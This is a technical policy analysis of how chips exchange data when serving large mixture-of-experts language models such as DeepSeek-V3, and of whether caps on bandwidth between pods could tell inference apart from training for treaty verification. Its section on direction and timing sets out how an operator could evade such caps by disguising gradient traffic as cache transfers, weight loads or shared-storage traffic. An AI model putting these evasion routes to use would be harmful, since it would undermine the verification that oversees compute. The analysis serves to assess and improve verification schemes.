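Spreading the experts over more chips also shortens the wait for each token. Each expert in DeepSeek-V3 consists of three 7,168-by-2,048 matrices, which take up about 44 MB at one byte per weight. If 16 H800s shared the model, each would hold 16 experts per layer, plus a copy of the shared expert, which processes every token. Over the 58 sparse layers, that comes to 43 GB, which takes about 13 milliseconds to read. DeepSeek used 144 chips for decode, each holding two ordinary experts and a copy of the shared expert per layer. Those weights take up 7.7 GB, which a chip can read in 2.3 milliseconds.

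Newer models are sparser still. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, uses six of its 384 ordinary experts for each token, according to *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, a 2026 benchmark report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 16 of 896, according to the cloud company Hyperstack. By the same arithmetic, 256 tokens per expert would take a batch of about 16,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 14,000 for Kimi K3.

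### Ten megabytes for each token

In expert-parallel serving, each chip usually computes attention for its own group of users. Engineers call sending a token to its experts "dispatch" and returning the results "combine", as *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) explains.

The technical report supplies the numbers for DeepSeek-V3. The model has 61 layers, of which the first three are dense, and a width of 7,168. The vectors travel out at one byte per value and return at two. If all eight experts are on other chips, one token requires

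8 experts × 7,168 values × 3 bytes × 58 layers ≈ 10 MB.

The token's identifier takes up 2 bytes, so about five million times as much data moves inside the copy as leaves it. (The figure of 190 KB per layer given earlier is a little higher because it includes a trip to the shared expert. DeepSeek's service avoids that trip by keeping a copy of the shared expert on every chip.)

An operator can reduce this traffic when several of a token's experts are on the same chip, by sending the vector there only once. *INC-MoE* (2026) gives the probability that a chip holds none of a token's k experts, when N chips share E experts equally and the model chooses among them evenly:

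C(E − E/N, k) / C(E, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For DeepSeek-V3 on eight chips, the probability is 34%, so a token's vector goes to an average of 4.6 of the other seven chips. Sending a separate copy for each expert would take seven transfers. With only two experts per layer on each chip, as in DeepSeek's decode unit, two choices seldom fall on the same chip and the saving nearly disappears.

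DeepSeek's limit of four servers per token, known as node-limited routing, also reduces network traffic. Each token's vector crosses the network once per server, and NVLink forwards it to the right chips inside, which caps network traffic at about 5 MB per token. DeepSeek uses this forwarding for training and prefill. For decode, it sends each vector directly to its destination chips to save time, so the full 10 MB can cross the network.

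The company reported that each eight-chip server produced an average of 14,800 tokens per second during decode, or 1,850 per chip. At 10 MB per token, each chip sent and received about 18 GB/s. In Scher and Thiergart's Llama example, gradient traffic averaged only about 1 GB/s per chip over the 128 chips of a pod. The 144 chips of a decode unit exchanged about 2.7 TB/s with one another, while the unit sent out roughly 0.5 MB/s of text.

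For prefill, DeepSeek reported 73,700 input tokens per second per server, but 56.3% of input tokens came from stored caches and needed no new calculation. That leaves each chip about 4,000 tokens per second to process. A prefill unit has four servers, so a token's data goes to at most three others, and each chip's network traffic is at most 15 GB/s.

An inspector measuring traffic between the chips that run one copy of the model would have trouble telling this inference traffic from training traffic, because the forward pass in training includes the same exchanges. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) counts 116 dispatch and combine operations in one forward pass of a model like DeepSeek-V3.

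### How link speed limits the answer

Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast such a model could answer if communication were the only limit. They assumed that each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, each visiting nine experts including the shared one. One round of dispatch and combine then takes

(3 bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000) / bandwidth.

At 50 GB/s, this takes 121 microseconds. Two batches take turns, one communicating while the other computes, so each layer takes 242 microseconds and all 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds. The first two rows below are their results, and the others apply the same formula to slower links.

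| Link per chip, one direction | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 900 GB/s (NVLink in a 72-chip rack) | 0.8 ms | about 1,200 |
| 50 GB/s (400 Gb/s data-center network) | 14.8 ms | 67 |
| 12.5 GB/s (100 Gb/s network) | 59 ms | 17 |
| 1 GB/s | 0.74 s | 1.4 |
| 0.125 GB/s (1 Gb/s network) | 5.9 s | 0.2 |

Real services are slower. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens per second over the 50 GB/s network. The formula also leaves out the fixed delay of each message. A small message takes up to 3.7 microseconds over InfiniBand, which DeepSeek uses, so the 116 messages sent in sequence for each token add less than half a millisecond. If each message took 5 milliseconds, as it might between distant sites, they would add about 0.6 seconds per token.

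Extra bandwidth eventually stops helping. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's engineers describe splitting the experts into small groups, so that a chip calculates with one group while it exchanges data for the next. Each visit to an expert takes 6hd arithmetic operations and 3h bytes of traffic, where h is the model's width and d is the expert's inner width. A chip can therefore hide all its communication as long as

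operations per second / bytes per second ≤ 2d,

which is 6,144 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They recommend that chip designers aim for this balance, because more bandwidth would bring little benefit.

A chip running at full speed still needs high bandwidth to keep communication from slowing it down. SemiAnalysis lists 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each chip in Nvidia's GB200 rack. At that speed, a chip would need 814 GB/s, slightly less than the 900 GB/s it has. A 50 GB/s link could keep up only until the chip reached about 6% of its peak speed. Decode runs well below peak speed and needs less bandwidth, which explains how DeepSeek manages with 50 GB/s.

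A poor layout can make inference much slower. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 192 configurations. Communication accounted for 96% of the average completion time, and the slowest configuration took 21 times as long as the fastest. The DeepSeek engineers measured less time for communication than for calculation, but the simulated average includes layouts that no competent operator would choose. It is therefore better evidence of how much a mismatch between model and network slows inference than of how a tuned service behaves.

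### How many chips services use

DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report describes a prefill unit of 32 H800s and a decode unit of 320, with one expert per layer on each decode chip. By February 2025, the decode unit had shrunk to 144 chips. Neither decode unit would fit in Scher and Thiergart's pod of 128 chips, and the larger one would also exceed the 256 chips in the US government's example of a Fixed Set.

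Other engineers have built similar systems. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that the team behind the serving software SGLang made an open reproduction of DeepSeek's service on 96 H100s. The developers of vLLM, a rival program, reached 2,200 tokens per second per chip on H200s in several servers, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests, partly by overlapping communication with calculation. Huawei's CloudMatrix384, a system of 384 Ascend chips, can spread DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as V3, over 320 processor dies with one expert on each. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that the SGLang team achieved nearly five times the decode throughput per chip of its H100 setup on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips.

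The last column of the table multiplies each throughput by 10 MB. The result is slightly higher than the actual traffic when some of a token's experts are on the same chip as the token, or when the operator sends the vectors in a more compact format.

| Service or test | Hardware | Output tokens per second per chip | Expert traffic per chip, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, own service | 144 H800s per decode unit | 1,850 | 18 GB/s |
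| Huawei | CloudMatrix384, 320 dies | 1,943 | 19 GB/s |
| vLLM | H200s in several servers | 2,200 | 22 GB/s |
| LMSYS | 96 H100s for prefill and decode together | 2,790 | 28 GB/s |
| LMSYS | GB200 rack | 13,386 | 134 GB/s |

DeepSeek and the vLLM team used 400 Gb/s network links, which carry 50 GB/s, more than they needed. The GB200 result would need more than twice that bandwidth. In prefill, the same rack processed 26,156 tokens per second per chip, which corresponds to 261 GB/s.

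Western companies publish less about their services, but SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind also run wide expert parallelism in production. Verification researchers have taken this into account. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that one copy of a model may involve heavy communication among "dozens or low hundreds" of chips.

### Racks against eight-chip servers

The best evidence on what is lost by running each copy of a model on only a few chips comes from SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, a test from May 2026. It compares the GB200 rack with servers that each contain eight B200s, chips of the same generation. Each B200 has 900 GB/s of bandwidth to the other chips in its server, the same as in the rack, but only 50 GB/s to chips in other servers. Engineers could spread the model's experts over as many as 32 chips in the rack, but never spread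 them over more than eight in the server runs.

| Tokens per second for each user | Rack, tokens per second per chip | Servers, tokens per second per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 60 | 11,017 | 9,185 | 1.20 |
| 100 | about 6,780 | 3,047 | 2.2 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.4 |
| 175 | 826 | 429 | 1.9 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |

The rack's advantage depends on how fast the operator wants to serve each user. At 25 tokens per second, an eight-chip server can process batches large enough to use its experts efficiently, and the cost per token is almost the same as on the rack. At 250 tokens per second, the batches are so small that spreading the experts across more chips hardly helps.

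The ratio of 4.4 is somewhat uncertain because SemiAnalysis interpolated the rack's figure at 125 tokens per second per user from measurements at 91 and 164. The gap is smaller when two measured points are compared. The rack produced 1,149 tokens per second per chip at 164 tokens per second per user, and the servers produced 577 at 151.

Results for other models vary. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* compared systems in August 2026 on a coding workload, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second. A server of eight B300s delivered 6,083 tokens per second per chip, 24% less than the corresponding GB300 rack, and a B200 server delivered 13% less than a GB200 rack. For the older Kimi K2.5, SemiAnalysis found that the rack's links raised peak throughput from 4,021 to 12,587 tokens per second per chip.

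Servers sometimes run a model more cheaply than racks do. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* reports this result for MiniMax M3, though nobody had tuned the software for spreading the model across many chips, and the program that assigns requests to chips could become a bottleneck. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that AMD's MI355X, which has no rack-scale links, gave more performance per dollar on Kimi K3 than Nvidia's GB300 rack over part of the range.

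Nvidia's next rack, Vera Rubin, improves on the GB300 rack more when each user is served faster. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) analyses results that the cloud company CoreWeave obtained from an early Vera Rubin rack running DeepSeek-R1. Per megawatt, it produced about twice as many tokens as a GB300 rack when each user received up to 100 tokens per second, and roughly four times as many at around 200. Much of this gain comes from faster chips and memory rather than from the links between chips.

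### Fitting a large model on a few chips

The size claim still has a good defense, because chips have gained memory and engineers have learned to store weights in 4 bits, so very large models fit on few chips. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* reports that DeepSeek-R1 ran on two GB300 chips, each processing 22,476 prompt tokens per second, not far below the rate on the GB200 rack. With prompts of 2,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, throughput was 3,072 tokens per second per chip.

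AMD runs trillion-parameter versions of Kimi K2 on four MI355X chips, so one eight-chip server holds two copies. AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark* reports up to 5,370 tokens per second per chip. That is 43% of the per-chip rate SemiAnalysis measured for Kimi K2.5 in Nvidia's rack at the same prompt and answer lengths, though the chips and software also differed.

The weights of Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, take up 1,561 GB, so they fit in the 2,304 GB of memory on a server with eight B300s. The benchmark result of 6,083 tokens per second per chip came from servers of this kind, although the cloud company Spheron notes that the model's developer recommends 64 or more chips. Hyperstack also ran Kimi K3 on 32 older H100s in four servers, at a rental price of $64 per hour. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that a 3-bit format in the Rubin chip could reduce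 the weights to about 1,094 GB, small enough to fit on four Rubin chips.

Small groups of chips have other advantages. In 2025, engineers deployed DeepSeek-R1 on H20s, using one eight-chip server for prefill and 16 chips for decode. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) explains that this setup met their targets for response time and limited how many chips a fault would affect. Each server produced 5,700 output tokens per second, 39% of what DeepSeek got from an H800 server. The H20's slower arithmetic probably explains part of the difference.

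One server can even generate tokens faster than a rack when it serves a single user. In August 2026, software called TileRT generated 340 tokens per second for one user of GLM-5, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, on eight B200s. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives 181 as the previous record, set on a GB300 rack. But TileRT can handle only one request at a time on each server, which limits total throughput. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) shows a similar trade-off on H20s with extra memory. One server gave a single user 271 tokens per second, or 34 per chip. When engineers spread the experts over 16 chips and served many users, throughput rose to about 580 tokens per second per chip.

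These examples all support the size claim but not the internal claim, because the chips in each server still have fast links to one another. A computer costing about $10,000 with one consumer GPU is a better example for the internal claim. Zhao and colleagues note that it can run the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second, with no links between chips. That is much faster than the single-card systems of 2023, partly because a sparse model uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. But 20 tokens per second for one person is about 1% of what one chip produced in DeepSeek's service.

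### What weak links would cost

If every chip had a slow link to every other chip, expert parallelism would be a poor choice. At 1 GB/s and 10 MB per token, each chip could handle only 100 tokens per second, 5% of what DeepSeek achieved.

A pipeline would work better, because it sends only about 14 KB per token from each chip to the next. Suppose 16 H800s each hold a sixteenth of the model. After loading the weights, they have 609 GB of memory left in total, enough for about 1,740 users with caches of average length. To keep every chip busy, the operator divides the users into 16 groups, each at a different stage of the pipeline. For each new token, a group must wait while each chip in turn reads its share of the 671 GB of weights and of the group's caches. At 3.4 TB/s, this takes 0.21 seconds.

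The next table compares that arrangement with DeepSeek's service and with a similar pipeline on four Rubin chips. The pipeline figures are upper limits because they assume full memory speed and no software or network delays.

| Arrangement for DeepSeek-V3 | Link speed needed per chip | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, 144 H800s, measured | 18 GB/s | 20–22 | 1,850 |
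| Pipeline of 16 H800s, at best | 0.12 GB/s | 4.8 | 520 |
| Pipeline of four Rubin chips, at best | 0.5 GB/s | 24 | 8,300 |

On H800s, an operator restricted to links of about 1 Gb/s could still serve the model, but it would need at least three and a half times as many chips, and its customers would wait more than four times as long for each answer. Adding chips to the pipeline would let the operator serve more people but would not speed up any answer, because each token would still have to wait for all the weights to be read.

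Newer chips make weak links easier to tolerate. Four Rubin chips linked at only 0.5 GB/s could in theory match the speed that DeepSeek's users got in early 2025. DeepSeek-V3 can also guess the token after next and check the guess in the same pass, which makes generation about 1.8 times as fast, according to Zhao and colleagues. But models have also grown. Reading Kimi K3's 1,561 GB at Rubin's memory speed takes 81 milliseconds, so without guessing tokens ahead, a pipeline could give each user at most 12 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis tests coding services at 50 tokens per second, and Ibarra and colleagues' comparison implies that the "fast modes" companies sell for their best models run at about 100.

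Operators can therefore still serve a large model when the links between all chips are weak, but serving is slow and often uneconomic. They could not serve the largest models quickly, because adding more weakly linked chips cannot shorten the wait enough. A rule that left the links inside eight-chip servers alone would do much less harm. Operators would lose between 13% and 24% of their throughput when serving Kimi K3 at 50 tokens per second, and more than half when serving DeepSeek-R1 at 100.

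## What data now crosses from one pod to another?

The claim about external traffic holds only if each copy of a model handles its requests from start to finish, but many operators now split that work among machines. The data that crosses a pod's boundary therefore depends on which machines the pod contains.

| Data | When it crosses a pod's boundary | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Text | With every request | In and out |
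| Images and video | When the service accepts or produces them | In and out |
| KV caches for decode | When prefill and decode run in different pods | Out of the prefill pod, into the decode pod |
| KV caches from shared storage | When a user or program continues an earlier conversation | Mostly in |
| Model weights | When the operator loads or updates a model | In |
| Expert traffic | When one copy spans several pods | In and out |

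Text still needs little bandwidth, though more than in 2024. An agent (an AI system that works through a task in many steps) usually resubmits the whole conversation at each step. *PDD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster that can handle over 80 requests per second, averaging 64,000 tokens each. At 2 bytes per token, that is about 10 MB/s for the whole cluster, 80 times the 2024 cap for one pod. Images and video can add more traffic, but still far less than gradients would.

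### A cache for every prompt

When prefill and decode run in different pods, the prefill pod has to send out the KV cache of every prompt. The 2024 calculation assumed that a pod of 128 H100s reads 40,000 prompt tokens per second with Llama 3.1 405B. The model has 126 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, so at 2 bytes per number the cache for one token takes up

2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes,

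which agrees with the total that Zhao and colleagues list. The pod would therefore send

40,000 × 516,096 bytes ≈ 21 GB/s.

That is about 240,000 times the 85 KB/s that the prompts themselves need. Ordinary training needs 131 GB/s for gradients, which is now about six times what serving needs, down from 1.5 million times when only prompts were counted.

DeepSeek-V3 has a much smaller cache. Each of its 61 layers stores one compressed vector of 576 numbers per token instead of separate keys and values, according to *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026). That makes 61 × 576 × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token, which again matches the figure from Zhao and colleagues. At 40,000 tokens per second, the pod would send only 2.8 GB/s.

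But a sparse model reads prompts much faster than Llama does. In its test on H100s, LMSYS measured 52,300 prompt tokens per second for each eight-chip server, so 128 of these chips would read about 837,000 per second. The table compares the resulting traffic with the gradients of DeepSeek's own training run, in which the largest batches took about 20 seconds each. If one copy had filled each pod of 128 chips, every pod would have sent its 1.34 TB gradient at 67 GB/s. (The earlier figure of 134 GB/s assumes a ten-second step.)

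| Pod of 128 chips, all reading prompts | Prompt tokens per second | KV caches sent | Gradients sent in training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 rate | 40,000 | 21 GB/s | 131 GB/s | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, same rate | 40,000 | 2.8 GB/s | 67 GB/s | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, LMSYS's rate | 837,000 | 59 GB/s | 67 GB/s | 1.1 |

At a realistic prompt-processing speed for DeepSeek-V3, the gap nearly disappears. It disappears entirely if many prompts repeat earlier text, because the prefill chips don't reprocess that text but the decode chips may still need its cache. DeepSeek's servers each averaged 73,700 prompt tokens per second, including repeated text, which would produce 83 GB/s of cache traffic for 128 chips.

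In some newer models, the cache grows more slowly because most layers store a fixed amount of data however long the prompt is. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured several models on servers with eight H200s. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, a server produced caches at 60 Gb/s when running MiniMax-M2.5, which has ordinary attention layers, and at 2.6 Gb/s when running Ring-2.5-1T, a larger model with the newer kind of layer. For 128 chips, those rates come to 120 GB/s and 5.2 GB/s, and even the lower rate is more than 40,000 times the 2024 cap.

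Smaller caches may not reduce the total data sent between pods for long. *Topology-Aware Data Movement* argues that demand depends on how many requests run at once and how long they are, and that a smaller cache lets a system handle more requests. For example, DeepSeek-V3's cache is a seventh the size of Llama's, but at the measured rate its pod would send nearly three times as much data.

A cap that allowed this traffic would do little to hinder training. Under a 21 GB/s limit, a developer training Llama could comply by exchanging gradients every seven steps instead of every step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their prototype did not account for KV caching.

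### How far apart operators place the two stages

In June 2025, *Beyond the Buzz* still described adoption of separate prefill and decode as limited, but by April 2026 *Prefill-as-a-Service* called it standard for large-scale serving. Operators normally keep both stages in one data center, on a fast network, because the caches would overwhelm slower links. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes production-tested software that sends each layer's cache as soon as the prefill chips have computed it, so the transfer overlaps with the rest of the calculation.

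Even within a data center, transferring the KV cache can take longer than prefill. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) analysed a week of records from one application at Alibaba and found that, in the median hour, the average transfer took 1.10 times as long as prefill. *Beyond the Buzz*, by contrast, calculated that existing data-center bandwidth was enough for DeepSeek-R1. The results are compatible because R1's cache is compressed, and because a short new message in a long conversation can require little prefill but a large cache transfer.

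Engineers are now trying to put the stages in different data centers, mainly so that each can run on the chips that suit it best. Moonshot's case study used a trillion-parameter model with mostly fixed-size layers. In it, 32 H200s read the prompts with more than 19,400 tokens of new text, about half of the requests, while a cluster of 64 H20s read the shorter prompts and wrote all the answers. The H200s sent out an average of 13 Gb/s, or 1.6 GB/s, a figure the team calculated from the speed of each stage rather than measured on the connecting link.

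Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro across two data centers joined by a 20 Gb/s line, using 344 H100s for prefill and 256 H200s for most of the decoding. The caches for 80 prompts of 64,000 tokens take up about 23 GB, so sending that much every second would require over 180 Gb/s. But on average, 90% of each prompt repeated earlier text, whose caches the decode chips had kept. Only the caches for the new text had to cross, which cut the required bandwidth by a factor of up to ten.

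Transfers still took up to 20 seconds for prompts with little repeated text. For these prompts, a few H100s near the prefill chips began writing the answer while the cache was in transit. They sent the distant chips only the IDs of the tokens they had written, and the distant chips recomputed the caches for those tokens. For 100 tokens, this meant sending 1.5 KB instead of 4.6 MB. One request in ten waited longer than 9.8 seconds for its first token, compared with 10.4 seconds when the team ran everything on H100s in one data center.

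Neither paper describes a production service, and Wang and colleagues call their results preliminary. But both papers show that operators have a commercial reason to send caches farther than they do now.

### Caches from shared storage

Traffic from stored caches remains even when prefill and decode share a pod. When a conversation continues, the service can fetch the cache for its earlier part instead of computing it again. *Mooncake* (2024) describes a system that pools a cluster's ordinary memory and disks for this purpose. In DeepSeek's service, 342 billion of the 608 billion prompt tokens processed in one day came from caches on disk, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). At 70 KB per token, reading these caches required an average of 278 GB/s. DeepSeek's throughput figures imply that about 1,800 chips were in use, which works out to roughly 20 GB/s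 per 128 chips.

Agents need much more data. For *DualPath* (2026), Wu, Chen and colleagues at DeepSeek and two universities collected records of agents that averaged 157 turns per task. In a typical turn, the agent added 429 tokens to a conversation of about 32,700, so the service could load the cache for 98.7% of the prompt from storage. With DeepSeek-V3's cache stored at one byte per number, the service would load about 1.1 GB per turn and 180 GB over the whole task, for a conversation whose text takes up only 112 KB.

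Wu and colleagues found that these reads filled the 400 Gb/s storage link of each eight-chip prefill server, while the decode servers' links were mostly idle. They loaded some caches through the decode servers instead, which raised throughput by up to 1.87 times. The 16 servers of a 128-chip pod could read 800 GB/s in this way, six times the gradient traffic in the Llama example.

A verifier could also require the storage to be inside the pod. In Wu and colleagues' test of a DeepSeek model, the caches in active use took up 69 to 681 GB, which fits on ordinary disks. They warn that the real figure would be larger, because their agents never had to wait for tools such as a web browser. If waiting made each task three times as long, the same chips could serve three times as many agents, and the caches would take up nine times as much space, or about 6 TB. That is still manageable, but the operator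 would have to direct each returning user to the pod that holds the right cache, or recompute it.

### Loading weights and dividing a copy between racks

Weights cross the boundary less often. Loading DeepSeek-V3's 671 GB once every 48 hours averages 3.9 MB/s, still 31 times the 2024 cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights either in short bursts, like those in the 2024 proposal, or through a server that the verifier trusts and that checks them first.

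A service that keeps the same model for weeks rarely needs to load weights. In reinforcement learning, however, the inference chips need new weights as training proceeds. If inference and weight updates happen in different pods, a limit on how often operators can load weights would hinder the training.

Expert traffic is the hardest to fit under a bandwidth cap. Suppose DeepSeek split its 144-chip decode unit into two pods, each a rack of 72 chips. Each chip exchanges about 18 GB/s with the others, and half of that would cross between the pods, for a total of about 660 GB/s in each direction. This is ten times the gradient traffic of DeepSeek's training run. A cap high enough to allow it would not obstruct training, so one pod has to contain the whole copy of the model.

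### One boundary around both stages

The remedy is to put prefill, decode and the storage for their caches in the same pod. Only text, images and occasionally weights would then have to cross the pod's boundary, so a low bandwidth cap would again separate serving from ordinary training. But holding both stages in one pod makes the trade-off over its size harder.

The daily totals for DeepSeek's service in early 2025 imply about 105 prefill chips for each 144-chip decode unit, so a group containing both would have needed roughly 250 chips. That is twice the size of the 2024 pod, but within the 256 chips of the US government's Fixed Set example.

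Smaller groups can also work well. Wu and colleagues ran both stages on 48 chips, which finished the tasks of 2,000 agents in 3,167 seconds. With 24 times as many chips and agents, the run took almost the same time, 3,201 seconds. The larger system was therefore no more efficient, although the team had not tuned it and expected it to handle sudden bursts of requests better.

Prefill and decode can also fit in one rack. In LMSYS's test on Nvidia's GB200 rack, each copy of the model doing decode used 48 chips, and each copy doing prefill used two to four. In a 72-chip rack, the remaining 24 chips could process about 630,000 prompt tokens per second while the 48 decode chips generated 640,000 output tokens. These rates are well balanced if prompts and answers are equally long.

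The next table shows roughly how quickly each group could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit for a training run in the 2025 draft treaty. The estimates assume that an H100-class chip sustains the 400 trillion operations per second that Meta achieved, and that a GB200 chip is 2.5 times as fast.

| Enclosed group | Chips | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' smaller system | 48 | 20 months |
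| GB200 rack | 72 | 5 months |
| Pod in the 2024 calculation | 128 | 7.5 months |
| DeepSeek's decode unit and its share of prefill | about 250 | 4 months |
| Both sites in Wang and colleagues' test | 600 | 7 weeks |

Doubling the number of chips halves the time, so enclosing a whole service instead of one small serving unit loses much of the protection. Because chips keep improving, the limit would have to be on the group's total computing power, while allowing enough memory for a large model and its caches.

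For operators, the main drawback of small groups is lost flexibility. One pod may have too many long prompts while another has idle prefill chips, but using those chips to relieve the first pod would mean sending caches across the boundary. If all the chips in a pod are the same, the operator can reassign some between prefill and decode as demand changes. A pod that combines specialised prefill and decode chips leaves less room to adjust.

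Operators would also lose the savings from connecting different chips in different places. Moonshot estimated about 15% more throughput for the same money than with H20s alone. Wang and colleagues reported 32% to 37.5% more requests per unit of cost than with H100s alone. These savings come from using better-suited chips for each stage, so an operator that could install both kinds in the same pod would keep much of the benefit. For chips already in use, that would often mean moving them between data centers.

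### Direction and timing

A KV cache usually moves one way, from prefill to decode, when a particular request needs it, whereas gradients pass in both directions at every step. *ARK* (2026) notes that the transfer's destination, size and start time are known once prefill is complete. Storage traffic is also lopsided. In Wu and colleagues' records, each turn read cache for about 50 times as many tokens as it added.

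A simple rate cap limits only bytes per second, so a cap that allows a 60 GB/s stream of caches also allows a 60 GB/s stream of gradients.

Separate bandwidth caps on sending and receiving would help in the simplest case. A prefill pod could send data quickly but receive it slowly, and a decode pod could do the reverse. Neither could then take part in ordinary data parallelism or in a training pipeline.

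Real services would need exceptions that weaken this rule. A pod that sends caches out and regularly loads new weights has a fast path in each direction, so a developer could send gradients out as caches and bring the updated model back in as weights. Similarly, if pods can write to and read from shared storage quickly, one pod could write its gradient there for another to read. Wu and colleagues' method also moves caches from decode servers to prefill servers, the opposite of the usual direction. If operators reassign chips between prefill and decode, the permitted direction would have to change too.

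Timing is easy to disguise too. An operator could cut DeepSeek-V3's gradient into about 4,800 pieces of 280 MB, the size of the largest caches in Wang and colleagues' transfer test, and send them at irregular intervals. An inspector with a reliable record of requests could check whether each transfer matched a prompt of the right length, but a meter that only counts bytes doesn't provide that record.

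## Have measurements confirmed the gap between training and serving traffic?

In 2024, the case for an interconnect limit was based only on calculations from published figures. In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic on real hardware and found the predicted gap. Training sent at least 100,000 times as much data between servers as answering text requests did. This is good evidence for models that fit inside one server, but they did not test anything like a large commercial service.

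### A test with four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two 80 GB A100s. An ordinary 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s) Ethernet link connected the servers. These A100s had no NVLink, so the two chips in each server communicated through the host computer at about 32 GB/s in each direction, roughly a ninth of the NVLink bandwidth of an A100 in a production server. On each server, a small program read the network counters and sent them to a database every 15 seconds. The rates are mostly five-minute averages.

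The training runs used Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model with 8 billion parameters, and a small sparse model from the Mixtral family. Each run spread its model over all four chips with the memory-saving variant of data parallelism. Plain data parallelism would have sent about a third less data per training step, a small difference compared with the gap between training and serving traffic.

For serving, Llama 2 70B answered written requests with up to 1,024 tokens each. Two other models generated images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and five-second video clips.

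| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, dense or sparse model | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, with almost nothing in between |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating video | Below 1 MB/s, with long pauses |
| Answering in text | About 10 KB/s on average |

(One of their charts shows training at about 1 GB/s, which is where the lower ratio of 100,000 comes from. The main runs give 200,000 or more.)

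Sarbakysh and Moskvin sometimes call the text workload "distributed inference", but the model ran on a single server. Its two chips must have exchanged a lot of data for every token, and none of that data crossed the link between the servers. The 10 KB/s figure is the traffic between one complete copy of the model and the outside world. The measurement therefore supports the claim that a copy needs little external bandwidth, but it doesn't test whether the chips within a copy need little bandwidth between them.

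The ratio also depends on how busy the servers were. Training kept the chips fully occupied, whereas the experimenters chose how many requests to send during serving. In the comparison with images, they sent one text request every two seconds and got answers of about 500 words, or 3 KB, which comes to only 1.5 KB/s. A busier server would have sent more and narrowed the gap, but by a factor far smaller than 100,000.

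If the 10 KB/s figure comes from a run at the same request rate, most of that traffic was not answer text. Prompts, packet headers and formatting probably made up much of the non-answer traffic. Estimates based on 2 bytes per token omit this overhead, but a real bandwidth limit would have to include it.

Image generation came much closer to causing a problem. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe its traffic as roughly an order of magnitude below training, but its 700 KB/s peaks are nearly 3,000 times lower than training's 2 GB/s. The traffic per chip is more worrying. At most four A100s produced those peaks, so 72 chips generating images at the same rate per chip would need at least about 13 MB/s, and newer chips are much faster.

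### A limit of 1 MB/s

Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 MB/s between servers. The limit could alert an inspector when traffic stays above 1 MB/s or the total passes 2 GB in an hour, or the network could enforce it as a hard cap. The ordinary training run in their comparison sent more than 10 TB, which takes about an hour at the speeds they measured but would take nearly four months at 1 MB/s.

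Compliant operators run into the limit when they load a model. Llama 2 70B takes up 140 GB at 2 bytes per weight, so loading it at 1 MB/s would take 39 hours and would set off the hourly alarm long before loading finished. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider this a small problem. An inspector could allow short bursts, and could also judge the traffic over a longer period.

It is harder to know how the limit should grow with the number of chips. The test's limit of 1 MB/s for a server with two chips allows 500 KB/s per chip. That is about 500 times looser than the 2024 cap, which allowed 125 KB/s for a pod of 128 chips, or about 1 KB/s per chip. Yet 1 MB/s would be too strict for a rack of 72 chips, even for text, because Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate elsewhere in their report that such a rack needs 1.4 MB/s. They suggest that negotiations start from a default of 1 to 10 Mb/s, but the top of that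 range is 1.25 MB/s, which is also below the rack's estimated need. They say their thresholds are specific to their models and cluster, and that a developer could negotiate a higher one. The test is therefore more useful as a method for choosing a limit than as evidence for a particular number.

This prototype's measuring software ran on servers that the developer controlled, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable." They think a company could begin with it as a voluntary measure, since engineers could install it in a few weeks and it reveals nothing about the content of the traffic, but a rival government would want something it could trust more.

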